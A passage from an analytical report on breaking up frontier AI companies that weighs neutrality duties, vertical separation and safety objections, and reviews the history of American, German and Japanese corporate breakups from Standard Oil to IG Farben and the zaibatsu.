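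- Similar buyers must get similar terms.
- A provider that reserves its strongest model for selected customers must publish its reasons, choose partners fairly and say what would allow a wider release.

The last duty has a safety exception. A company may hold back a dangerous model, provided it meets these conditions.

An auditor could send identical requests through a company's own app and through the access it sells, then compare delays and errors. Besanson and Celani suggest flagging differences above about 15% that persist over a week without a documented reason. This partly answers the complaint that discrimination is too hard to detect, because response times are easier to compare than private discounts on cloud contracts. The comparison would still be imperfect, since a company's own app may be faster for innocent reasons, such as stored answers to common questions.

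Besanson ranks separation as a "last resort" because it "destroys economies of scope", meaning the savings from running AI models and apps together. He asserts this ranking without deriving it. He does not model what would happen after a separation, and he sets economies of scope to zero when he compares the four companies. If anything, his formula supports separation, which would set *m* to zero, as in the vertical arithmetic. His model also covers the link between AI models and apps, not the one between clouds and AI models.

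The better argument for duties is that a regulator can tighten or withdraw them as the industry changes, but can hardly put a divided company back together. Crandall also preferred conduct remedies, because he judged that most past breakups had failed.

### More holders of dangerous models

The safety objection applies to horizontal breakups. Suppose a court divided OpenAI and gave both successors the weights of its best model. Two companies would then have to protect those weights from thieves, and either could release the model or train a more dangerous one. If a single mistake could cause a catastrophe, safety depends heavily on the least careful company. Adding a company can then increase the danger even if it is as careful as the others.

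A breakup would also make it harder for AI companies to keep an agreement to hold back, for the same reasons that larger cartels are harder to hold together. One company can decide on its own to delay a product, but if it were split in two, both successors would first have to agree.

This argument comes more from AI safety research than from competition law. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman gave an early version in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a model in which extra teams can make an AI disaster more likely. Critics of open-weight releases also fear the spread of dangerous abilities. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes one of them, Papadatos, as saying that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Neither source is about breakups, and a breakup would spread a model far less widely than publishing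 its weights. Goldstein and Salib take the risk of human extinction seriously, but call it "orthogonal" to market power and leave it out of their argument.

This objection mostly does not apply to vertical separation, because separation does not necessarily add frontier developers. If Barnett is right that limits on partnerships keep independent developers out, those limits would even reduce the number of developers.

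### How the objections conflict

An opponent of breakups cannot easily hold all of these views at once. If trailing companies catch up within months, the market is competitive, and a breakup would do little to lower prices. But it would also do little harm to safety, because dangerous abilities would spread almost as fast without a breakup, and they are already spreading. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

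A breakup would make the world much more dangerous only if the leading companies have something that others cannot soon get. If they do, supporters of breakups are right that capability is concentrated, and a lead that matters so much for safety probably also gives those companies market power.

One can partly reconcile the two views. Followers seem to lag by six to seven months in hacking, compared with about four in general ability, and a few months may be enough for defenders to fix the worst weaknesses. The first company to develop a dangerous ability also has to decide how to handle it before anyone else has it. So the number of companies at the very front could matter for safety even when ordinary customers have plenty of choice. But this claim is narrower than either objection.

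The argument for neutrality duties also conflicts with the claim that the market is open. Besanson assumes that app makers depend on one provider, and he accepts that the provider has less motive to discriminate when they can switch easily. If switching is easy enough, there is little discrimination for either neutrality duties or separation to prevent.

Supporters and opponents of breakups disagree about these facts:

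1. Whether the successors of a divided company stay separate and compete, as American courts intended in oil, film and telephones.
2. Whether a breakup lasts after the government that imposed it has left, as the Allies did in Germany and Japan.
3. Whether dividing a leading company speeds up innovation or removes the money and shared knowledge behind it.
4. Whether authorities can carry out a separation more quickly and reliably than they can enforce rules of conduct.
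5. Whether a court could divide a developer's weights, staff and chips and leave two working companies.
6. Whether more independent developers would cause more accidents, misuse and racing.
7. Whether smaller companies would be less able to abuse the power that advanced AI gives them.

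## What happened after the American breakups of 1911, 1948 and 1984

American courts have broken up few large companies, so most of the evidence on whether the resulting companies stay separate and compete comes from four cases: Standard Oil and American Tobacco in 1911, the film studios in 1948 and the Bell telephone system in 1984. All of this evidence concerns market power rather than safety.

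Crandall counts 423 American monopolization cases in all, including 87 criminal cases, which all ended in fines. Of the 336 civil cases, 95 ended in structural remedies, but in 32 of these the court only barred firms from certain kinds of business, such as selling television reruns, without dividing them.

In 43 of the remaining 63 cases, separate firms had coordinated their prices, and the court often only had to dissolve a trade association. In another 17, a company had grown by merger. Only three cases divided a company that had done neither: IBM, the Kansas City Star newspaper and Bell. Standard Oil and American Tobacco had both absorbed many separate businesses, so the courts had existing companies, factories and brands to separate. A court dividing OpenAI would have far fewer of these.

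Crandall examined nine cases closely and found clear benefits in only one, the Bell breakup. He thought a simpler rule would have worked just as well even in that case. His work for Microsoft, which he disclosed, is a reason to check his interpretation, although most of his figures come from official statistics and earlier histories.

### Standard Oil (1911)

Standard Oil of New Jersey was a holding company that owned the shares of the refining, pipeline and oil-producing companies John D. Rockefeller and his partners had built or bought since 1870. In May 1911, the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring it to distribute those shares to its own stockholders, and by the end of the year the companies were legally independent.

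Historians disagree about the number of successors. Comanor and Scherer (1995), in *Rewriting History*, count 34, and Crandall counts 38. The higher number probably comes from counting subsidiaries. According to an early article in Time's *Business* section, the parent held stock in 38 other companies before the breakup. The parent seems to have kept a few of these, so 34 is the better count of independent companies.

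Only ten of Standard Oil's successors were refiners, and each worked in its own region, too far from the others to start competing with them soon. The court had made each company independent with whatever it owned at the time, so some were not complete businesses. Standard Oil of Kansas had no pipelines or sales network, and South Penn Oil produced crude oil but had no pipelines to move it.

The successors also had the same owners. According to Time, twelve men controlled most of the parent's stock, and each now held the same proportion of every successor. *Standard Oil Trust*, a press report from New York that August held in Papers Past, relayed financiers' view that the trust was "no less a trust" than before. More than a decade later, Time still wrote of the successors that "practically they act as one corporation".

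Investors did well out of the breakup. Rockefeller's fortune grew from about $300 million in May 1911 to more than $900 million by the end of 1913, according to an essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. One possible explanation is that shareholders did not expect to lose their monopoly profits. Gasoline sales were also booming, and the market may have undervalued the old company because it had published so little about itself. Reksulak and colleagues (2004), in *Titan Agonistes*, tested several explanations of this kind and found support for none. They also found no statistically significant reaction in the share price to the main events of the case.

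Standard's share of American refining capacity had already fallen from 82% in 1899 to 64% in 1911, when the court acted, mainly because drillers had found oil in places Standard did not control. Texas, Oklahoma, Kansas, California and their neighbours produced 7% of American crude oil in 1899 and nearly two-thirds by 1909. In Pennsylvania, Standard had dominated the industry through its pipelines. The new fields were so large, and some so close to the sea, that competitors such as Gulf Oil and the Texas Company could build their own pipelines.

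By 1920, Standard Oil's successors together had about 50% of refining. If Standard's share had kept shrinking at its pre-breakup rate of roughly 2% a year, it would have reached about 53%, so the breakup might account for three percentage points of the decline. That estimate is uncertain because the 1920 figure measures the oil that refineries used, while the earlier figures measure capacity.

However, the combined share is a poor guide to what the breakup changed. One company with 64% of a market adds 4,096 points to the concentration index, while ten equal companies with 50% between them add only 250. The breakup greatly reduced concentration if the successors acted independently, but hardly at all if they acted as one company. In the early years they were probably closer to acting as one, because the same twelve men held so much of each company.

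The evidence on prices is weak. Crandall used annual data from 1889 to 1917 to compare the price of crude oil before and after the breakup, allowing for economic growth, electricity production and the new oil fields. After 1911, the price was about 50 cents a barrel higher (in 1958 dollars) than those factors would predict. But the 95% confidence interval implied by his figures runs from about 70 cents lower to $1.70 higher, which is too wide to distinguish a substantial effect from none.

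The price of crude oil is also an awkward measure of the breakup's effect, because Standard bought crude and sold refined products. A successful breakup should have raised the price of crude and lowered the price of refined products. Crandall could not run the same test on refined products because he lacked annual prices for the whole period. The price of gasoline nearly doubled between 1909 and 1917, but in those years millions of Americans bought cars and the First World War increased exports.

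Some of Standard Oil's successors merged again fairly early. The U.S. Department of Justice records that in March 1930 the government asked a court to stop Standard Oil of New York from merging with Vacuum Oil, another successor. The government lost, and the merged company later became Mobil. The biggest mergers came at the end of the century. BP, which already owned Standard Oil of Ohio, merged in 1998 with Amoco, formerly Standard Oil of Indiana. In 1999 Mobil merged with Exxon, formerly Standard Oil of New Jersey. Chevron, formerly Standard Oil of California, is still independent of both BP and the merged Exxon and Mobil. None of the merged companies came close to the 64% of American refining that Standard had in 1911.

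### American Tobacco (1911)

American Tobacco made 86% of American cigarettes in 1910 and most of the country's chewing tobacco, pipe tobacco and snuff. After the Supreme Court ruled against it, a lower court approved a plan that divided its brands and factories within a few months. American Tobacco kept 37% of national cigarette production, a new company called Liggett & Myers received 28%, and P. Lorillard received 15%.

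American Tobacco had also bought R. J. Reynolds, according to EBSCO, and the breakup made Reynolds independent again. Reynolds sold few cigarettes until it launched Camel in 1913. The brand was so successful that Reynolds soon joined American Tobacco and Liggett & Myers as one of the industry's "Big Three".

The breakup of American Tobacco made the cigarette market much less concentrated, but smokers gained little. American Tobacco's share of cigarettes alone had contributed about 7,400 points to the concentration index, while the shares of its three main successors contributed about 2,400 in total. Crandall's figures show that the inflation-adjusted price of ordinary cigarettes rose by about 10% between 1910 and 1913, while that of the more expensive "Turkish" brands fell by about 6%. The companies competed mainly through advertising. From 1912 to 1949, the four largest earned an average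 of 17.5% a year on their tangible assets after debts, about the same rate as the old trust.

As in the oil breakup, the largest shareholders kept important positions in all three main successors. Critics at the time objected to this and to how few companies the plan left. The court that approved the plan replied that it was a court of law and not a commerce commission.

In 1940 the government charged the big tobacco companies with conspiring to monopolize the industry. A jury convicted American Tobacco, Liggett & Myers and Reynolds, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict in 1946. The original charges, reproduced in Applied Antitrust (1940), also named Lorillard, but it was not among those convicted. The prosecutors had no written agreement to show the jury. Time reported that they relied on circumstantial evidence, such as simultaneous price increases and the fact that the companies' buyers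 did not bid against each other for tobacco.

The breakup of 1911 was not clearly to blame. In its 1946 opinion, the U.S. Supreme Court called the new monopoly "completely separable" from the old trust, but added that the same group of companies had run the industry for over a generation and that this had made it easier for them to control competition. Reynolds first competed fiercely with the others and later joined them, so the conspiracy was probably not just a habit left over from the trust. Three large companies that sold similar products and met at the same tobacco auctions had good opportunities to coordinate, whatever their history.

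The conspiracy also shows the risk of relying on market shares. The concentration index, calculated from the Court's table of each company's share of cigarette production, fell from about 1,970 in 1937 to about 1,760 in 1939, even though the jury found that the companies were conspiring during those years. The 1939 figure is just below the threshold for a "highly concentrated" market in today's American guidelines. The three companies had made 91% of American cigarettes in 1929, according to the Sixth Circuit's *American Tobacco Co. v. United States* (1944), and by 1939 they made 68%. Cheaper brands and growing companies such as Philip Morris had taken the rest.

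The companies and their executives paid a total of $255,000 in fines, which was small compared with the three companies' profits of $72.8 million in 1939 alone.

The tobacco successors began to merge much later than the oil companies did. American Tobacco sold its cigarette business to Brown & Williamson in 1994, Brown & Williamson's American business merged with Reynolds in 2004, and Reynolds bought Lorillard in 2015. The successors stayed separately owned for almost a century, but the largest ones were acting together less than thirty years after the breakup.

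### The film studios (1948)

Eight companies took in 95% of the money that American cinemas paid to rent films in the early 1940s. Five of them also owned cinemas: Paramount, Loew's (the owner of MGM), RKO, Warner and Twentieth Century-Fox. A court found that the eight had fixed ticket prices and used agreements to control which cinemas could show a film and when. In 1948, the Supreme Court largely agreed and told the lower court to consider making the five give up their cinemas. Two settled, and the lower court ordered the other three to give up theirs by 1952.

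This vertical separation created no new film studios, but it was meant to give independent filmmakers a better chance of getting their films shown. The decrees dealt with common ownership more carefully than the 1911 orders had, by requiring shareholdings in the cinema chains and the film companies to stay separate.

The film companies nevertheless kept most of their market. RKO left the industry in 1957 because of troubles under its owner, Howard Hughes. The other seven had 76% of American film rentals in 1948 and still had 70% to 72% in 1966–67. No large new distributor appeared for almost twenty years, until two television networks entered the business. Meanwhile, the big distributors' annual releases fell from 248 films to about 150, and independent producers also cut back.

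By Crandall's figures, cinema tickets cost about two-thirds more in real terms in 1967 than in 1948. Ticket prices rose by 36% between 1948 and 1958, while consumer prices in general rose by 20%. From 1958 to 1967, ticket prices rose by 69% and consumer prices by 16%. Distributors took much of the gain, as their share of ticket sales rose from 30% to 46%.

Television makes these numbers hard to interpret. Cinema attendance fell by more than two-thirds between 1948 and 1958, and halved again by 1967. Crandall argues that such a collapse in demand should have pushed prices down, particularly if the government had just broken a cartel. But an industry that had lost five-sixths of its customers was very different from the one the court had tried to reform, and its prices could have risen for many reasons.

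Crandall suggests two ways the decrees might have failed. The banned agreements may have helped the companies plan and distribute films efficiently, so that banning them raised costs. Or the companies may have kept colluding without any formal agreement. Trade papers printed each cinema's weekly takings, so if a cinema dropped a successful film early to show another one, the distributors could guess that a competitor had offered it a lower price. Crandall has no direct evidence of such collusion, but public information of this kind can help companies police a secret agreement.

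Another possible cause applies to any vertical separation. A company that owns both films and cinemas adds one profit margin to the price of a ticket. If the films and cinemas belong to two independent companies with market power, each adds its own margin, and the final price can be higher. Separating cloud companies from AI developers could raise prices in the same way, unless competition kept at least one margin small.

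The studios eventually returned to showing films as well as making them. Crandall dates this to about thirty years after the 1948 case, when they moved into cable television. In 1986 Paramount's parent company also bought a chain of cinemas, and Warner soon became a part-owner. A court ended the decrees in 2020.

### The Bell System (1984)

The Bell System was the largest private employer in the United States in 1974, with about a million workers. Its parent, AT&T, provided more than 85% of local telephone service and 85% of long-distance service. AT&T's subsidiary Western Electric made 82% of the country's telephone equipment, according to *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022).

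A long-distance company could not reach its customers without connecting to the local networks, and Bell owned most of them. Equipment makers had a similar problem. Competitors complained for years that Bell refused to connect them, and the government sued AT&T, Bell's parent company, in 1974. Under the settlement, AT&T gave up its local networks on 1 January 1984, and seven regional companies took them over. AT&T kept the long-distance business, Western Electric and most of the research laboratory. The breakup is the closest American precedent for separating cloud computing from AI models, because it took a facility that everyone needed away from a company that competed with the facility's users.

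Competition in long-distance calls grew quickly. AT&T had 90% of the revenue in 1984, ten years after its competitor MCI entered the market. AT&T's share fell to 67.5% by 1989 and 44.5% by 1997, when MCI had 19% and Sprint 10%. The concentration index fell from about 8,100 to roughly 2,500 between 1984 and 1997.

Equipment purchases changed even faster. Bell's companies bought 92% of their equipment from Western Electric in 1982 and 58% in 1986, according to figures that Watzinger and Schnitzer take from Olley and Pakes's *The Dynamics of Productivity in the Telecommunications Equipment Industry* (1996). The number of companies making telephone equipment rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987. The buyers were largely the same local telephone companies and still needed the same kinds of equipment, but they no longer shared an owner with Western Electric. This is probably the best American evidence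 that common ownership had distorted a company's choices and that separation could correct the distortion.

The breakup did much less for competition in local service. Each regional company kept a near-monopoly in its own territory, so a household in Chicago had no more choice of local telephone company in 1985 than in 1983. The seven companies were not competing for the same customers, even though the industry looked less concentrated in national statistics. The decree also barred them from most long-distance service, which kept seven potentially strong competitors out of that market.

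Crandall accepts that the Bell decree increased competition in long distance, but he attributes this to a conduct rule that came with it, equal access, which made the local companies connect every long-distance company on the same terms as AT&T. He points to Canada, which opened long distance to competition in 1992 and required equal access without breaking up its dominant telephone company. By 1999, newcomers there had 35% of the market. American newcomers did not reach that share until 1990, sixteen years after MCI's entry. Britain had neither a breakup nor an equal-access rule, and British Telecom still had about 73% of its market in 1998.

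The comparison supports equal access, but it is weaker evidence that the breakup was unnecessary. Canada acted almost a decade after the United States, when the technology was more mature, and two of its main newcomers operated under the names AT&T and Sprint. Its regulator had also seen how equal access worked in America. In the United States, the companies that had to provide equal access no longer owned a long-distance business to protect. Nobody knows how hard an intact Bell would have resisted the rule, but its earlier treatment of competitors suggests quite hard. Equal access also would not have given Bell's local companies a reason to buy less from Western Electric.

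After Congress replaced the decree with new rules in 1996, the separated companies began to merge. SBC, the regional company based in Texas, bought the one in California in 1997 and the one in the Midwest in 1999. In 2005 it bought AT&T itself and took its name, and in 2006 the new AT&T bought BellSouth. These purchases reunited five of the eight companies from 1984. Two others had merged in 1997 and later became Verizon.

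The mergers did not fully recreate the old Bell System. AT&T had voluntarily spun off its equipment business after the breakup, and they did not bring it back. By 2006, most customers could also choose a mobile phone or telephone service from their cable company. The separation of local and long-distance service lasted about two decades, while equipment has remained separate from telephone service.

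### How long the companies stayed apart

The table lists the first large merger that reunited businesses the court had separated, and the most important later ones. For the film studios, the first entry is the earliest purchase of a cinema chain by one of the five companies that had to give up their own.

| Breakup | First large reunion | Years after breakup | Later reunions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil, 1911 | Standard Oil of New York and Vacuum Oil, 1931 | 20 | Exxon and Mobil, 1999 (88 years) |
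| American Tobacco, 1911 | Reynolds and American Tobacco's former cigarette business, 2004 | 93 | Lorillard, 2015 (104 years) |
| Film studios, 1948 | Paramount's parent and a cinema chain, 1986 | 38 | Warner becomes part-owner soon afterwards |
| Bell System, 1984 | Four of the seven regional companies become two, 1997 | 13 | AT&T, 2005, and BellSouth, 2006 (21 and 22 years) |

How long a breakup lasts depends heavily on the government's attitude to mergers. The regional telephone companies started to combine a year after Congress ended the decree. The government tried and failed to stop Standard Oil of New York's merger, but it allowed Exxon and Mobil to merge on conditions. A breakup could therefore last longer if the original decree banned mergers between the successors for a long time, or if regulators were stricter about approving them.

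The date when successor companies merge is also a late and unreliable sign that a breakup failed. The tobacco companies conspired more than sixty years before any of them merged, and the oil companies had common owners from the day of the breakup. In contrast, the Bell companies merged after AT&T had lost half of the long-distance market.

Even the shortest interval, 13 years, is longer than OpenAI has existed. If the worry is what AI companies will do in the next ten years, a breakup that held for only 13 could still be useful, provided the successors competed from the start. Judged by early competition, the four cases look rather different than they do in the table. Long-distance telephone companies and equipment makers competed quickly. The oil successors mostly did not, because they had separate territories and the same shareholders. The tobacco companies competed much more on advertising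 than on price.

### Comparisons with companies that stayed whole

Dominant companies often lose market share without a breakup, so a fall in share after a breakup does not prove that the breakup worked. Alcoa supplied about 90% of American aluminium in the late 1930s. A court ruled in 1945 that it had monopolized the market, but did not split up its American business. Instead, the government sold two newcomers, Reynolds Metals and Kaiser, most of the aluminium plants it had built during the war. By 1958, Alcoa had 36% of the country's capacity. Crandall found that the plant sales did not noticeably lower prices. United Shoe Machinery's share fell from 85% to 62% between 1953 and 1963 under a decree that mainly changed the terms on which it leased its machines.

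Judging what a breakup achieved requires knowing what would have happened without it. Crandall mostly compares an industry before and after the decree, and tries to allow for other changes. Comanor and Scherer compare Standard Oil with United States Steel, which was formed by a merger in 1901 with about 60% of American steelmaking capacity. The government sued to break up United States Steel too, but the Supreme Court left it whole in 1920, despite finding that it had worked with its competitors to control prices (Page 2012, *Standard Oil and U.S. Steel*).

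Comanor and Scherer follow the oil and steel industries from 1899 to 1939, comparing market shares, productivity, plant size, the gap between prices and costs, and foreign trade. Just after Standard Oil's breakup, the two industries performed about equally well. By the 1930s, however, competition had become stronger in oil refining, and Standard Oil's successors had stopped losing market share. Competition in steel remained mild. United States Steel kept its prices high, which let smaller companies grow comfortably, and it steadily lost market share. American steel companies were then badly prepared for the imports of the 1960s and 1970s.

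From this Comanor and Scherer conclude that the breakup did little harm in the short run and was clearly beneficial in the long run. Their comparison has the form

effect of the breakup = (change in oil) − (change in steel).

This is correct only if oil and steel would have changed equally without the breakup, and there are good reasons to doubt that. The motor car created huge new demand for oil, and newly discovered fields brought in large competitors such as Shell. Either change could have made oil more competitive by the 1930s even if Standard had remained whole. Steel had no equivalent of the new fields. The two companies also differed before the court decisions, since United States Steel had a smaller share of its market and relied on competitors to help keep prices up. With only one industry on each side, no statistical method can separate the effect of the breakup from the effects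 of all these other differences.

Crandall's test of oil prices has the opposite weakness. It ends in 1917, six years after the breakup, so it could not detect an effect that appeared in the 1930s. *Does Antitrust Policy Improve Consumer Welfare?* (Crandall and Winston, 2003) repeats his verdict on Standard Oil. It cites Comanor and Scherer for the early decline in the company's market share, but its account of the case does not discuss the long-run benefit they found.

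The two sides therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both find little change in the first years after 1911. They differ about the following decades, for which Comanor and Scherer have at least one comparison and Crandall has none. Scherer (2011) adds in *Standard Oil as a Technological Innovator* that patents on oil refining increased after the breakup. This fits the more favourable view, but here too other causes may explain the increase. The Standard Oil breakup probably did some good, slowly, but the available evidence doesn't show how much.

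The comparison also suggests that doing nothing does more harm than Crandall's review implies. United States Steel lost its dominance without a court order, as opponents of breakups would predict, but this took decades, and customers paid its high prices in the meantime.

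## What happened after the Allied breakups in Germany and Japan

American courts ordered the breakups of 1911, 1948 and 1984 to restore competition. The Allies who occupied Germany and Japan after 1945 broke up companies mainly because they believed that concentrated industry had helped both countries go to war. The Allied breakups are therefore the closest precedent for dividing AI companies to limit the companies' power, but they provide no evidence on accidents or misuse.

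### What the Allies wanted

The Decartelization Branch, the antitrust office of the American military government in Germany, wanted to teach Germans that "political democracy cannot long survive the disappearance of economic democracy" (Crane 2023, *De-Nazifying by De-Cartelizing*). American policy in Japan rested on the same belief. *Contemporary Economic History of Japan* (Takeda 2004) describes planners who thought a huge concentration of companies was undemocratic "by definition".

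Many other officials cared more about economic recovery. When the Branch proposed to break up makers of ball bearings and locomotives, the American military governor, General Lucius Clay, refused because he wanted Germany "off the back of the American taxpayer". At its peak, the Branch had 94 lawyers and investigators. After the chemical company IG Farben, it identified 70 more companies and cartels to divide or dissolve, but Crane considers IG Farben its only major success. By 1949 the Branch had effectively closed.

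John Stedman, the secretary of an official inquiry into the programme, gave four reasons for its failure. American officials disagreed about whether to punish Germany, disarm it or strengthen it against the Soviet Union. Few Germans supported the programme, partly because they had little experience of competitive markets. Britain and France gave little help. Many of the American officials in charge were businessmen who disliked antitrust law at home too.

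### The German banks

After the war, Commerzbank, Deutsche Bank and Dresdner Bank were the only active banks with branches across Germany, and the Allies believed they had contributed to the Nazi war effort. Huber (2021) reports in *Are Bigger Banks Better?* that their successors together made only 21% of loans to businesses and households in 1951. The three banks were therefore far from a monopoly, and an ordinary competition authority would have had little reason to divide them.

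In 1947 and 1948 the Allies split the three banks into 30, each confined to one federal state. Dresdner Bank became eleven banks, Deutsche Bank ten and Commerzbank nine. The new banks had unfamiliar names, and independent custodians kept them separate. But the old managers still ran them, and each branch kept its customers. Because banking was local, branches in different states had not competed with each other, so the breakup gave borrowers no more banks to choose from.

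The Allies meant this division to be permanent, but the Cold War changed American priorities. A law of March 1952 let the banks merge within three large zones, which left nine of them by the end of the year. From then on, the directors of Dresdner Bank's successors met about six times a year, and so did the directors of Deutsche Bank's successors, although the law still required the zones to stay separate. West Germany became sovereign in 1955 on condition that the banks stay apart until at least 1956. It let them reunite from January 1957, and by 1958, about ten years after the breakup, the three national banks were operating under their old names again.

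Huber used these mergers to test whether larger banks serve their customers better. German companies usually stayed with the same banks for a long time, and 96% of those that regularly used one of the successor banks in 1951 still used one in 1960. If size helped, these companies should have grown faster after the mergers than companies with other banks. Huber digitized old company directories, which list the regular banks of about 5,900 companies and employment growth for about 2,300.

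In most studies of mergers, the banks choose when to merge and may do so just when they expect their customers to prosper. Here, the managers had wanted to reunite from the beginning, and the law determined when they could. The two groups of companies had also grown at similar rates between 1949 and 1951. In his strictest test, Huber compared only companies whose banks the Allies had broken up. The 1952 law changed nothing for banks in North Rhine-Westphalia, because that state was already a separate zone, so he could compare those banks' customers with the customers of merging banks just across the state border.

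Between 1951 and 1956, employment at customers of the merging banks grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly than at other companies. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8 points slower to 0.6 points faster, so a small benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely.

Some borrowers did worse after the mergers. Companies that were small, young or had little property to pledge were hard for banks to judge on paper. These companies replaced bank loans with other sources of money, and those that could not sell shares also added jobs more slowly. Regional committees had decided on loans before 1952. The merged banks made these decisions more centrally, and the new decision-makers probably knew less about local business owners.

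The merged banks did not become measurably more profitable or efficient than nine comparable banks, and they took on riskier new customers. But the comparison includes only three merging banks, so it could easily miss a modest gain in efficiency.

Executives at the merging banks were the clearest winners. Their pay rose by 251% between 1952 and 1960, compared with 102% at other banks. The banks also received more press coverage. The news magazine *Der Spiegel* mentioned them by name 15 times in the almost five years before the 1952 law, 46 times in the next period of equal length, and 121 times in the one after that. In the *Financial Times*, mentions of the banks rose from 3 to 779, while mentions of Germany rose only about two and a half times.

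Press mentions, though a crude measure of influence, suggest that one large bank gets more public attention than ten small ones that do the same business. A breakup could therefore reduce companies' political influence even if, like this one, it does not give customers more choice.

Huber could not study the original breakup because there are no data for the years just after the war. But if reuniting the banks brought no visible gain, dividing them probably did little harm. This is less reassuring for AI, where each successor company would have to pay for its own training runs.

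### IG Farben

IG Farben was the largest chemical company in the world. It used slave labour during the war and built one of its most advanced factories at Auschwitz, and a subsidiary supplied the Zyklon B that the Nazis used for mass murder. The Allies seized the company in 1945. Crane dates the breakup to that year, but Poege (2022), in *Competition and Innovation*, gives good reasons to date it to 1952. At first, each occupying power simply ran the plants in its own zone. Stedman complained in 1950 that the plants were working together more closely than in 1945, although Poege thinks he exaggerated. The Allies settled the final structure in 1951, and the main successors became separate companies that winter.

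The borders of the occupation zones largely determined how the Allies split IG Farben. BASF formed around the works at Ludwigshafen in the French zone, Bayer around Leverkusen in the British zone, and Hoechst around its works near Frankfurt in the American zone. About a dozen smaller businesses also became independent, and the Soviet authorities turned the plants in their zone into state enterprises. The Americans had first wanted much smaller companies and created some in their zone, but by 1952 most of Hoechst was back together. The Allies dropped a plan to put the synthetic fibre plants into a single company, mainly because Britain supported Bayer.

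Dividing a company along military borders could easily have produced successors that lacked essential parts, as happened to some of Standard Oil's. IG Farben was easier to divide because it had never fully integrated its operations. Several large chemical companies had merged to form it in 1925, and regional units kept control of production and research. It had at least 25 research laboratories, and many of the units had their own patent offices. Almost all the central factories made a broad range of chemicals. This duplication may have been wasteful while IG Farben was one company, but it gave each large successor its own laboratories, products and experienced staff.

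The Allies mostly gave each IG Farben patent to the successor company that owned the site where the invention was made. BASF received more than 2,200 patents from its own units and only 26 from others. Every successor also got a free licence to use the rest of IG Farben's patents. Two companies can use the same invention at once, just as two can run copies of the same model weights, so the Allies did not have to deny any successor the use of a patent.

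BASF's *Who we are* says that the company initially had only its original factories in Ludwigshafen and Oppau, but still took part in the boom of the 1950s. By the early 1950s, the western successors together had returned to mid-1930s sales levels. In 1968, BASF, Bayer and Hoechst made more than half of Germany's chemicals, according to Time's *Germany* (1968). The German market was too small for all three, so they competed for exports, which had reached 56% of sales.

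It is less certain how hard the IG Farben successors competed with each other. They kept some of their traditional specialities. They also started with the same shareholders, because everyone who owned IG Farben stock received stock in each successor. Poege thinks this shared ownership may have weakened competition, as it seems to have done after the Standard Oil breakup. But the successors watched each other closely, did not fully return to their old cartel, and increased their patenting after 1952.

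The division has lasted. The successors began buying other chemical companies in the early 1960s, but Poege reports no major change to the structure of the breakup before 1970. BASF and Bayer are still separate companies more than seventy years later. Hoechst disappeared in a series of mergers in the late 1990s, and parts of it now belong to Sanofi and Celanese.

### Japan's family groups

A *zaibatsu* was a large group of Japanese companies controlled by one family. The family owned a holding company, which controlled the main operating companies, and these controlled many others. The three largest groups, Mitsui, Mitsubishi and Sumitomo, held 22.9% of the assets of all Japanese stock companies in 1945, according to FindLaw's *Zaibatsu and “Keiretsu”*.

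In Japan, the Americans began with the families that owned the zaibatsu, the country's large business conglomerates. Ericson's *The Wealth of Zaibatsu Owner Families* describes how, in October 1946, officials loaded 46 boxes of share and bond certificates from the head offices of Mitsui and Mitsubishi onto trucks and drove them away under armed guard. The officials worked for the Holding Company Liquidation Commission, a Japanese body that followed American orders. The commission took the shares of 83 holding companies and 56 family members, then sold them to employees, local residents and the public. A 1948 law forced 2,798 senior executives with ties to the families to resign.

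Most historians agree that this ended family control for good. Ericson finds a few exceptions, such as Kishichirō Ōkura, who got back a hotel and golf resort because its employees sold him their shares. Ericson also argues that the commission treated the families better than most accounts suggest, because it paid them in cash rather than in bonds they could not sell. But the families lost heavily to inflation and a separate wealth tax, and the combined net assets of the ten main family groups fell by 97% in real terms between the end of 1945 and the end of 1950.

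Under a law of December 1947, the occupation authorities in Japan marked 325 operating companies for possible reorganization but divided only 11. They made three others dispose of factories or equipment, and made four sell shares.

American policy had become much more lenient by then. An American review board arrived in Tokyo in 1948 and stopped many planned divisions. Sebald (1949), in *The Acting Political Adviser in Japan (Sebald) to the Secretary of State*, reported that 297 companies were already free of the law. He saw no consistent principle behind the board's decisions. The board had released Mitsubishi Electric, for instance, but found Hitachi, a smaller competitor, too concentrated. Only Oji Paper had finished dividing itself, and its successors still shared a building. A few companies the board had released, including Kobe Steel, split up voluntarily.

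The table lists the 11 divided companies. It follows Takeda, except for the last merger of Oji Paper's successors.

| Company | Main successors | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| Nippon Steel | Yawata Steel, Fuji Steel | Merged in 1970 |
| Mitsubishi Heavy Industries | Three regional companies | Merged in 1964 |
| Oji Paper | Tomakomai, Jujo, Honshu | Announced a merger in 1968 but did not complete it; two merged in 1996 |
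| Dai Nippon Brewery | Sapporo, Asahi | Stayed separate |
| Hokkaido Dairy Co-op | Hokkaido Butter, Snow Brand Milk | Merged in 1958 |
| Teikoku Textiles | Teikoku Hemp, Chuo Textiles, Toho Rayon | First two merged in 1951 |
| Toyo Seikan (cans) | Toyo Seikan, Hokkaido Seikan | Stayed separate |
| Mitsubishi Mining | Mitsubishi Mining, Taihei Mining | Merged in 1990 |
| Mitsui Mining | Mitsui Mining, Kamioka Mining | Stayed separate |
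| Seika Mining | Sumitomo's coal and metal mining companies | Stayed separate |
| Daiken | Itochu, Marubeni and two others | Stayed separate |

The first seven companies each worked mainly in one industry, and four of them had at least partly reunited by 1970. The last four combined different businesses, such as coal and metal mining, and only Mitsubishi Mining's successors ever merged again. Companies in different businesses probably have less to gain from merging, since a merger does not remove a competitor.

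The authorities were much harsher with the two great trading companies. In July 1947 they ordered Mitsui & Co. and Mitsubishi Corporation to split up. Mitsui became more than 220 companies and Mitsubishi more than 130. Most of these were very small and had little chance of replacing the old firms. The new companies gradually merged, until Mitsubishi Corporation reappeared in 1954 and Mitsui & Co. in 1959.

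### The effect on concentration

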